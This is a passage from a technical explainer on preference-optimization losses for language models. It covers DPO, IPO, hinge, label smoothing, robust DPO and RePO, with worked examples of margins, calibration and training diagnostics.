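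Wills and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate triangle-curl from data, so their theorems do not show how much it matters in practice. A direct estimate would need several annotators to compare all three pairs in each triangle, but typical preference datasets have only one or two comparisons per prompt.

### Policies that cannot express the right scores

Even when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, DPO can fail to reach its target probabilities if the policy has too few parameters to represent the annotators' scores. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies this case. A more flexible policy would solve this problem, but it would not help when preferences have a nonzero triangle-curl.

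The derivation of DPO assumes that a policy can assign any probabilities to responses, but changing a parameter of a real language model usually changes the probabilities of many responses together. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest scores the model can produce, as measured by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often that pair is compared in the data. This is the same weighted sum as in Pukdee and colleagues' theorem, but minimized over only the scores the model can produce.

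They give an example in which this makes the policy worse. It has three responses, which we can call best, middle and worst, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely relative to the worst, but it makes the best response less likely. At β = 1 the optimal policies are:

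| Comparisons in the data | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Middle and worst only | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Best and middle only | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| All pairs equally often | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |

If the data contain only comparisons of the middle and worst responses, DPO predicts those comparisons perfectly. But the policy then makes the middle response seven times as likely as the best one, and its average reward falls below that of the starting policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that the same reversal occurs when the data include all three pairs, if comparisons of the middle and worst responses greatly outnumber the others. Adding more data in the same proportions would not help.

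If the optimization succeeds, two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot reduce the average reward in this way, whatever the policy class. The starting policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores higher than it on the objective must also have a higher average reward. RLHF weights rewards by how often the policy produces each response, while DPO weights errors by how often the dataset compares each pair.

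Gopalan and colleagues prove their general results for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model and its implicit rewards are almost linear in the parameters. The example's calculation is exact for any β because its log-ratio differences are linear in θ.

AuxDPO, a proposed remedy, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty keeps the offsets, as a group, in directions that would not change the RLHF solution. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 25% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, before training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO.

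These results fit the theory but don't establish that a restricted policy class caused them. Two other DPO variants, which have no such offsets, scored 32% and 33% in the same test. The paper also notes that a language model typically has many more parameters than the dataset has pairs. Such a model may well be able to match the target on every training pair, and the restriction would then matter only for responses outside the data.

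### How accurate the predicted probabilities are

A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the pairs where it gives one response a 0.8 probability of being preferred, annotators prefer that response 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, evaluators group predictions into bins, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

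Calibration error is misleading when measured on sorted preference pairs. On the ten records for A and B, a model that correctly predicts 0.8 for A gives the chosen response 0.8 in eight records and 0.2 in two, but the sorted data has label 1 in all ten. The bins have errors of 0.2 and 0.8, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that only a classifier that outputs 1 for every chosen response could reach zero error this way. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating the uncertainty estimates of reward models, therefore adds a flipped copy of every pair with the opposite label. The bin at 0.8 then contains eight records with label 1 and two with label 0, and the error is zero.

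The closest evidence on calibration comes from separate reward models, which developers train with the same loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used MultiPref, in which four annotators compare each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators for each of 12,000 pairs. By their criteria, annotators' preferences diverged on 39% and 24% of the pairs. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and recorded the average probability that each model gave to the response it favored on held-out pairs:

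| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators agree on a preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

A calibrated model would give a probability near 0.5 on pairs that annotators consider tied. Skywork, a larger reward model that its developers trained separately, averaged 0.76 on the ties in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues also report that the reward models were about as decisive on pairs with diverging preferences as on pairs with high agreement.

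Majority voting changes the target. If annotators split 3 to 1 on a pair, training on all their labels gives a target log-odds of log 3, but training on the single majority label gives no finite target. Models trained on every annotator's label are less confident where annotators disagree, but they are also less confident where annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues found that even these models could not distinguish divided opinion from agreement.

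*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that the calibration error of reward models trained on UltraFeedback decreased as label noise increased. Randomly flipping labels moves the target probability toward 0.5. If 80% of labels favor one response, flipping 20% of all labels lowers the target from 0.8 to 0.68. Since calibration improved with these less confident targets, the models trained without added noise were probably overconfident on the test data.

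These results may not carry over to DPO. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compared DPO with separate reward models on Reddit post summarization, training both on the same pairs in the same order. DPO's implicit reward had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes and over four random seeds. The paper suggests that a reward model can easily change its score through its final linear layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. If the implicit reward orders pairs less accurately, its probabilities could also be further from the share of annotators who prefer each response.

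Calibrated preferences are also different from calibrated answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were correct. The paper attributes this to reward exploitation, but the target margins would also make calibration worse. In the classification tasks, the chosen response was always the training label and the rejected response was a random wrong label, so the target probability was 1 and the margin had no finite optimum.

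Even when the target is finite, a model that predicts annotators' preferences perfectly can be far too confident in its answers. The experiment used β = 0.05. At that value, a preference probability of 0.8 requires the ratio of two answers' probabilities to change by a factor of 4²⁰, or about 10¹². Over a long response this is a modest change per token, but if each answer is a single word, it amounts to near certainty.

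## Choosing the loss when labels are one-sided or wrong

Most preference datasets have one label per pair. If the policy can fit every label, the target log-odds are infinite and the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite margin. In the simplified policy with fixed features, this happens whenever some change to the parameters gives every pair a positive margin, because doubling that change doubles every margin, which lowers the loss. Statisticians call this *separation*, and it is a well-known reason logistic regression fails to converge.

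### Why a larger beta does not bound the margin

The constant β should control how far the policy moves from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that it stops doing so when labels are one-sided. They study the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

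Here p* is the share of annotators who prefer y to y′, μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and τ has the role of β. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy is the same as DPO's.

Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 adds 0.405 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60. If everyone prefers y to y′, the log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy gives y′ zero probability for every value of τ. The same can happen when preferences are not unanimous, because a small sample of labels can still be. If 80% of annotators prefer y, three randomly chosen annotators will all choose y about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

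Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three responses, a, b and c, and no prompt. The dataset had three records, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy had one parameter per response, and they trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, repeating each run with 10 random seeds. With DPO, the probability of response a went to 1 at every τ they tried. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. They consider this the more common case in real data, where many responses appear only once.

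The reward model in standard RLHF has the same infinite optimum. In practice, it underfits, partly because developers regularize it. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still has an effect during the RL stage. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

### What keeps margins finite in practice

The three-response experiment is an extreme case. Because Adam rescales the gradients, its steps don't shrink much when the pair weights fall. At a learning rate of 0.01, 18,000 steps can move a parameter by up to about 180, far more than a policy with three responses needs to become almost deterministic. Training a language model usually takes far fewer steps per pair.

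Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concede that early stopping can limit overfitting. Under plain gradient descent, an isolated pair's margin grows more and more slowly, so stopping at any reasonable time keeps it moderate. But the policy's distance from the reference model then depends on the number of steps and the learning rate as well as β. Early stopping also doesn't guarantee small margins, since the Qwen run on math problems reached a margin of 154 in 2,000 steps.

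Conflicting labels can also limit the margin when no pair appears twice. Suppose ten prompts are nearly the same question, and the shorter answer is labeled as preferred in eight cases and the longer one in two. If the policy treats the ten prompts alike, the trade-off is the same as with ten annotators on one pair, and the best margin is again log 4 = 1.386. A policy with enough capacity can memorize the two exceptions, which allows all ten margins to grow. How much conflict remains depends on how well the policy can distinguish the prompts and how many times it is trained on each one.

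### Three losses on the same margin

The remedy of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues is to replace the log-odds in their objective with the identity, Ψ(q) = q. They call the method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), and its loss is a squared error. Tang and colleagues place it alongside DPO and SLiC, an earlier method with a hinge loss, in a family they call generalized preference optimization (GPO). Every member applies a function f to the preference margin:

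| Margin m | Logistic (DPO): log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | Hinge (SLiC): max(0, 1 − m) | Squared (IPO): (m − 1)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 2.127 | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.263 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 16 |

At the example pair's margin of 1.2, the logistic loss still raises the margin, the hinge loss doesn't change it, and the squared loss lowers it toward 1. The squared loss is higher at a margin of 5 than at −2, even though the classifier is right about the pair only at 5.

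To see what each loss estimates, suppose a share a of annotators prefers response A to response B, and find the margin in A's favor that minimizes the expected loss:

| Share preferring A | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | no finite value | any value of 1 or more | 1 |

For margins between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss has a slope of 1 − 2a, so any majority for A makes a margin of 1 optimal. The optimal margin therefore shows which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is, so developers can't use it to identify contentious pairs or interpret it as a probability.

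The squared loss also captures the share a of annotators who prefer A, but on a different scale. The target for the margin m is 2a − 1, so (1 + m)/2 estimates a. Tang and colleagues therefore describe it as linear regression on the preference probability. The target never exceeds 1, but with one label per pair it is 1 for every pair, whether or not the preference is clear, and the loss penalizes margins above 1.

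Unlike the loss in the hinge column, SLiC's original loss applies the hinge to the policy's log-odds between the two responses, with no reference model, and adds an ordinary fine-tuning term to keep the policy from drifting. The version in the GPO family uses DPO's margin and drops the fine-tuning term.

### Where IPO's target comes from

Under the IPO objective, a response's reward is its average chance of beating another response. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) averages over responses from the reference model, and the IPO paper averages over the distribution that generated the dataset's responses. Either way, the reward lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^{1/τ}, however one-sided the labels are.

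To derive a loss, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use each record twice, once in each order. Let h be the log-ratio difference. In the order with the chosen response first, the target for h is 1/τ, and in the other order it is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term is constant, so the loss is lowest at h = 1/(2τ). The target for the margin τh is therefore 0.5, whereas the margin's target in the GPO version is 1. The two losses differ only in how they define the constant, with β in the GPO version corresponding to 2τ. Copying a value from one to the other without this conversion doubles or halves the target for h. At a constant of 0.1, the target log-ratio difference is 5 nats in the IPO paper's loss and 10 in the GPO version. The example pair's difference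 of 12 nats exceeds both targets.

With only two possible responses, equal reference probabilities and a unanimous preference, the optimal IPO policy gives the preferred response a probability of σ(0.5/τ). This is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10, whereas DPO's optimum is 1 for all three values. In IPO, τ therefore controls the distance from the reference model. Chen, He and colleagues chose IPO for their study of sampling partly because its optimum has an explicit formula that separates the effect of the sampling method from that of the reference model.

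IPO's fixed target can leave a pair ranked wrongly when the reference model strongly favors the rejected response. In the example, the reference model's log-odds are −10. At τ = 0.1, a policy with zero IPO loss raises them by 5, to −5, so it still gives the rejected response 148 times the probability of the chosen one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that zero IPO loss guarantees a wrong ranking whenever the reference model's log-odds are below −1/(2τ). Correcting the example pair would require τ below 0.05, which would also raise the target for every other pair.

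Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also compare the methods on four responses whose preferences include a cycle. The fourth response beats each of the others with probability 0.75. The first beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to the other two 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favored the fourth response and DPO favored the first, which they attribute to the first's 0.99 win probability over the second. This explanation is doubtful because, if every pair appears equally often in the data, the Bradley-Terry scores with the lowest logistic loss reproduce each response's average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth response and about 50% for the first. Fully trained DPO would then also favor the fourth, so the reported difference probably has another cause, such as uneven sampling or incomplete training.

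### How the losses compared in 2024

When the margin m is near zero, all smooth losses behave like a squared loss. The logistic loss is approximately 0.693 − 0.5m + 0.125m², and this quadratic is lowest at m = 2, twice the squared loss's target. Tang and colleagues conclude that DPO with a given β should initially regularize like the GPO version of IPO with half that β. At larger margins, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep raising the margin, but more and more weakly. The hinge loss stops raising it, and the squared loss pushes it back down, so these two losses hold the policy closer to the reference model at the same β.

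Experiments from 2024 compared six losses on summarization, training policies for 20,000 steps with each loss over a range of β. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the true judge. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates first rose and then fell. All six losses reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence, but at different values of β. That value was around 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version, and around 10 for most of the others. In a second evaluation, a PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed about equally well, with the best results at β between 0.1 and 1.

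These results suggest that much of the apparent advantage of one loss over another can come from comparing them at the same β. But they come from one task, and the judge in the first experiment was a model. They also concern the best checkpoints, which a developer can find only with a reliable evaluation during training. A loss with bounded margins may be safer for a developer who has to choose the stopping point in advance.

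Bounded margins do not guarantee a small KL divergence, because the loss constrains the policy only on responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence depends on the responses the policy produces. In the summarization runs, margins and KL divergence moved together when β was large, but the relationship weakened when β was small and the policy ended up far from the reference. All the losses share this limitation, although KL divergence varied slightly more with the logistic loss than with most of the others.

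### A confidently contradicted label

One-sided labels make margins too large, and wrong labels push them in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy has learned to favor accurate answers, and an annotator carelessly marks the inaccurate answer in a pair as chosen. If the margin on this pair is −5, its gradient weight is 0.993. A correctly labeled pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.0067, so the mislabeled pair has as much weight as about 148 such correct pairs.

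If all these pairs share the same features, the wrong labels lower the margin but don't reverse the decision. With one label in ten wrong and no other disagreement, the observed share of correct labels is 0.9 and the target margin is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. The greater danger is that a flexible policy memorizes the wrong records individually, and their high weights make this more likely.

### Label smoothing

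*Label smoothing* replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε, where ε is the presumed share of wrong labels. The cross-entropy then keeps both of its terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1 - \varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m) = -\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon m$$

The second form follows because reversing a label changes the loss by exactly the margin. Its slope is ε − (1 − p), which is zero when p = 1 − ε. The optimal margin is therefore

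$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.1, the optimal margin is 2.197, or a log-ratio difference of 22 nats at β = 0.1. Every pair has this finite optimum, even if the dataset has no conflicting labels. Beyond that margin the gradient reverses, so a pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of −0.093, and training moves its margin back toward 2.197.

Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, proposed this loss in 2023 under the name *conservative DPO*. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that it does not undo the effect of wrong labels. Smoothing lowers the weight of a record with a margin of −5 only from 0.993 to 0.893. It can also shrink a target margin that wrong labels have already shrunk. Suppose 80% of annotators truly prefer A and one label in ten is flipped at random. The observed share is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and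 smoothing at a rate of 0.1 lowers it to 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692. The target margin is 1.39 for clean labels, 1.05 for ordinary DPO on the noisy labels and 0.81 with smoothing.

### The correction in robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed-label loss where smoothing adds it, and rescale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon} = -\log\sigma(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

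Write L(m) for the ordinary loss with the correct label and L(−m) for the loss with the label reversed. A record has the correct label with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε, so the expected numerator is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(m) - \varepsilon L(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(-m) - \varepsilon L(m)\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,L(m)$$

The terms in L(−m) cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the loss on clean labels. Robust DPO therefore has the same target margin as DPO without noise. This margin is 1.39 when 80% of annotators truly prefer A.

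The correction increases the weight of every record, whether its label is right or wrong. At ε = 0.1, the increase is 0.125. Consider ten records of the same kind at a margin of 5 in the true direction, one of them with a wrong label. Under ordinary DPO, the nine correct records push the margin up with a total weight of 0.06, and the wrong one pushes it down with a weight of 0.99. Under robust DPO, these weights become 1.19 and 1.12. The difference, 0.07, equals the total weight of ten correctly labeled records under ordinary DPO.

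This cancellation does not happen when each pair has one label and the policy can fit each record separately. The robust loss on a single record falls without limit as the margin grows, reaching −0.62 at a margin of 5. Its push never drops below 0.125, whereas DPO's shrinks toward zero. Robust DPO thus removes the bias from random flips but worsens the problem of unbounded margins, and label smoothing does the reverse.

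Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also consider the exact likelihood of a noisy label, −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], from which they derive the smoothed loss as an upper bound. They reject it because its expected value differs from the clean loss. But its minimum is in the right place. The expression in brackets is the predicted share of noisy labels, and it matches the observed share exactly when σ(m) equals the true share. This loss can never exceed −log ε, which is 2.30 for ε = 0.1, so it treats confidently contradicted labels very differently:

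| Loss (ε = 0.1) | Weight at m = −5 | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = 1.2 | Weight at m = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.007 |
| Label smoothing | 0.893 | 0.400 | 0.131 | −0.093 |
| Robust DPO | 1.118 | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.132 |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 0.006 |

A record with a margin of −5 has almost no weight under the exact likelihood because the loss treats it as a labeling error. If the label was right and the policy wrong, training will correct the policy only slowly.

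### Experiments with flipped labels

To test these losses, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had a GPT-2 Large model continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps. The middle column below gives the target margins that follow from the formulas above if the policy cannot memorize individual flips, with smoothing at the true rate and the IPO paper's version of the squared loss:

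| Loss | Target margin | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clean labels | no finite value | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | no finite value | 0.99 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The rewards roughly follow the targets. With 60% of labels correct, the weaker losses still move the margin in the right direction, but only a little. Since the log-ratio difference is the margin divided by β, a smaller β would have let them move the policy further, and tuning β separately for each loss might have closed some of the gap. The flips were also independent and equally likely on every pair, as robust DPO assumes. Real annotators err more often on difficult pairs and may share a bias, for example toward longer answers.

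When they trained separate reward models on the noisy labels and then used PPO, smoothing did help. The mean reward was 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss.

On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, where the true error rate is unknown, they tried four values of ε for robust DPO and chose 0.1. They measured how much each method improved the win rate against the chosen responses, relative to the fine-tuned starting model. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 51% for robust DPO, 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing. The order was the same with GPT-2 Large and a Llama 2 judge. Smoothing used the ε chosen for robust DPO, so it might have done better with a different value.

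According to the paper's theory, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data when a fraction ε of the labels are wrong as it does with clean labels. This factor is about 1.6 at an error rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

### Cutting off the gradient

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) brought back the hinge loss in the form max(0, γ − M), where γ is a threshold between 0 and 1. M is the policy's average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Unlike the preference margin m, it uses no reference model. If the chosen response in the example has 50 tokens and the rejected one 100, M is −55/50 + 57/100 = −0.53. Because this is below γ, RePO would apply its full gradient to a pair that DPO's classifier already gets right.

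RePO gives a pair a weight of 1 if its M is below the threshold and 0 if it is above. SimPO uses the same M in a logistic loss with the weight σ(β(γ − M)), which approaches RePO's step as β grows. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 improved as β rose from 1 to 10. RePO, which has no β to tune, performed comparably to SimPO at large β, with win rates of 51.1% on Llama and 66.6% on Gemma.

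They argue that the threshold also filters the data. The share of pairs with no gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400, and the model performed best although only about half the pairs contributed to each update. The threshold still has to be chosen carefully, because raising γ increased the average M throughout, but the win rate rose and then fell.

RePO's comparison with SimPO is more informative for choosing a loss than its comparison with DPO, because RePO and SimPO use the same M. RePO also matched or beat DPO, but the two differ in the reference model and length normalization as well as the loss. RePO's threshold offers no special protection against wrong labels, because a pair that the model confidently ranks opposite to its label keeps a weight of 1. The extension RePO++ restores SimPO's graded weights below the threshold, so it gives these pairs more weight than borderline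 ones.

Wu and colleagues also justify the hinge as the convex envelope of the 0-1 loss, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it. This is true only for a bounded range of margins and a suitable scale. Over all real numbers, the envelope is zero everywhere.

### Whether the loss has to be convex

A *proper* loss has its lowest expected value when the predicted probability equals the true one. *DPO Unchained* builds a general theory of preference optimization from proper losses and a model of human choice that allows annotators to abstain. It argues that any valid pair of loss and reward functions can be combined with any choice model in its framework, so developers need not justify a loss by appealing to Bradley-Terry. The theory also permits losses that are not convex in the margin. Its monotonicity condition applies to people's choices: if A beats B more strongly than D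 beats E, and B beats C more strongly than E beats F, then A must beat C at least as strongly as D beats F.

The Savage loss, (1 − p)², is not convex in the preference margin, but it has the same target as the logistic loss. If 80% of annotators prefer A, its expected value is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0.8. All strictly proper losses share this target, but they trade off errors between pairs differently when the policy cannot match every probability.

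The Savage loss gives each pair a gradient weight of 2p(1 − p)², which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.013 at −5. A pair whose label the model confidently contradicts therefore gets about a twentieth of the weight of a new pair at zero margin, whereas DPO would give it about twice the weight. With one label per pair, the optimal margin is still infinite, but the weight shrinks much faster than DPO's as the margin grows, falling to 0.00009 at a margin of 5.

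*DPO Unchained* uses proofs and a toy experiment to show that non-convex losses are legitimate, not that they train better models. Convexity in the margin also matters less for language models than for logistic regression. A neural network's log-probabilities are not linear in its parameters, so even the logistic loss is not convex in those parameters. The practical drawback of a bounded loss is that pairs that start out badly misordered receive little correction. DPO's margins all start at zero, which limits this problem, at least early in training.

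Another approach keeps the logistic loss but multiplies each pair's loss by its own constant, for instance to reduce the influence of easy pairs. This changes the balance between conflicting pairs, but it cannot bound a margin. If a pair has one label and nothing opposes it, its optimal margin is infinite whatever the constant, and a smaller constant only slows the margin's growth. With the squared loss, a separate β for each pair sets a separate target for its log-ratio difference, so clear preferences can move the policy further than doubtful ones.

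### Matching the loss to the labels

The logistic loss is the natural choice when pairs have several independent labels, or when the preference probabilities matter, because its margins are log-odds. It also suits a developer who can evaluate checkpoints and stop training in time. In that case, tuning β is likely to help more than changing the loss, judging by the experiments of Tang and colleagues.

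If labels are mostly correct but one-sided, and nobody can monitor the run closely, a loss with a finite target margin is useful. The squared loss and label smoothing both have one. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 allows the larger margin of the two, keeps the logistic loss's gentle growth for misordered pairs, and adds only one term to the code. The squared loss penalizes misordered pairs far more heavily, reaching 36 at a margin of −5, so a few wrong labels can dominate a batch. The hinge loss doesn't pull back pairs that are already well separated, but it gives up the logistic loss's probabilities.

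When labels are often wrong, the best choice of loss depends on how the errors arise. Robust DPO has the best results when the errors are random, their rate is roughly known, and the data contain enough similar pairs for the correction to average out. Its constant push on the margin is a drawback on a small dataset that the policy can memorize. The Savage loss and the exact noisy likelihood directly reduce the influence of isolated errors, but there is less evidence for them in preference training. None of these losses can correct an error that annotators share. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training with any of these losses will favor the wrong answer.

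## Reading loss, margin and accuracy during training

Whichever loss a developer chooses, the trainer logs much the same quantities: the average loss and margin, reward accuracy, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. With the logistic loss, a normal run starts at a loss of 0.693 and an average margin of zero. The loss then falls, the margin rises and reward accuracy climbs above 50%.

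The average loss can rise above its starting value even when most pairs have positive margins. The following table shows three possible states of a set of ten pairs:

| Margins | Average margin | Reward accuracy | Average loss | Loss at the average margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven at 0.5, three at −0.2 | 0.29 | 70% | 0.571 | 0.559 |
| Seven at 2, three at −0.2 | 1.34 | 70% | 0.328 | 0.233 |
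| Seven at 3, three at −3 | 1.20 | 70% | 0.949 | 0.263 |

Between the first row and the second, the loss falls but accuracy stays the same, because the policy has only become more confident about pairs it already classified correctly. The same pattern appears when the margins of misordered pairs move toward zero without crossing it. Averaging the margins of the misordered pairs separately shows which is happening.

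In the third row, the average margin looks healthy, but the loss is higher than at the start of training. The last column helps detect this. The logistic loss is convex, so the average loss is never below the loss at the average margin, and a large gap between them means the margins are widely spread. A developer can calculate this gap from the two logged averages alone.

Small samples make reward accuracy noisy. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 6 percentage points on a batch of 64 pairs and 2 points on a held-out set of 500. A change of a few points from one batch to the next means little.

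### Training loss and held-out loss

During the first pass through the data, the trainer computes the loss on each batch before updating on it. If each prompt appears in only one pair, the logged training loss is effectively a held-out loss, and the training and held-out curves should stay close. A gap at this stage suggests that the held-out pairs come from a different source or are harder. From the second pass on, the policy has already seen every training pair, so the training loss also reflects memorization and often drops abruptly.

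If the training loss falls while the held-out loss stays flat, the extra fitting no longer helps on new pairs. If the held-out loss rises while held-out accuracy stays flat, the policy is becoming overconfident, as in the third row of the table. A loss that plateaus well above zero may simply reflect disagreement among annotators.

Training on one pair changes the margins of held-out pairs in the same way that it changes the margins of other training pairs. Im and Li show this in a simplified model with one-token responses and fixed internal features. In their example, a model learns to say "Yes" to statements a risk-averse person would make. Similar training statements labeled "Yes" raise the margin of a new statement about safe investments, and similar ones labeled "No" lower it. Once the training pairs have saturated, the held-out margins nearly stop changing too.

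### A second pair with the same margin

The loss and the margin combine four log-probabilities into one number, so very different changes to the policy can look identical in the logs. Here is the pair from the earlier sections beside a second one, both at β = 0.1:

| | First pair | Second pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | −60, −50 | −60, −40 |
| Policy log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | −55, −57 | −62, −54 |
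| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | +5, −7 | −2, −14 |
| Preference margin | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Loss | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Policy's log-odds for the chosen response | +2 | −8 |

In the second pair, both responses are less likely than under the reference model, the chosen one by a factor of about 7 and the rejected one by a factor of about 1.2 million. The margin is positive because the rejected response lost more probability, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the policy still gives the rejected response about 3,000 times the probability of the chosen one, so the pair counts as wrong for *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the policy makes the chosen response more likely.

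The reference model's log-odds for this pair are −20. The policy's log-odds are −20 plus the log-ratio difference, so the ranking flips when that difference reaches 20 nats. At β = 0.1 this is a margin of 2, where the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-2}\right) = 0.127$$

Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove the general version. If the reference model's log-odds in favor of the rejected response are c, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most log(1 + exp(−βc)). For the first pair, c is 10 and the threshold is 0.313, so the policy ranks the pair correctly at a loss of 0.263. When the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, c is zero or negative, and any loss up to 0.693 preserves the ranking.

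The threshold depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, the second pair's ranking would flip only when the loss fell to 0.000045, although the policy would still have to move the same 20 nats. A very low threshold can therefore result from a large β or from a badly mistaken reference model.

### How often tuned models ranked pairs correctly in 2024

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on up to 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. Most of the tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60%. The UltraFeedback scores are better than they look, because each prompt has four responses and the model had to put all four in the right order. A random ordering does that only about 4% of the time.

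On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, they compared the actual accuracy with the idealized one, here the median over a range of β:

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Median ideal | Accuracy per token | Median ideal per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

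The last two columns use probabilities normalized for length. Chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their total probability. Ten more tokens with a probability of 0.4 each lower the log-probability by 9.2 nats, nearly the whole 10-nat gap in the first example pair. This probably explains why the unnormalized accuracies are below 50%. But even after normalization, the models did little better than chance.

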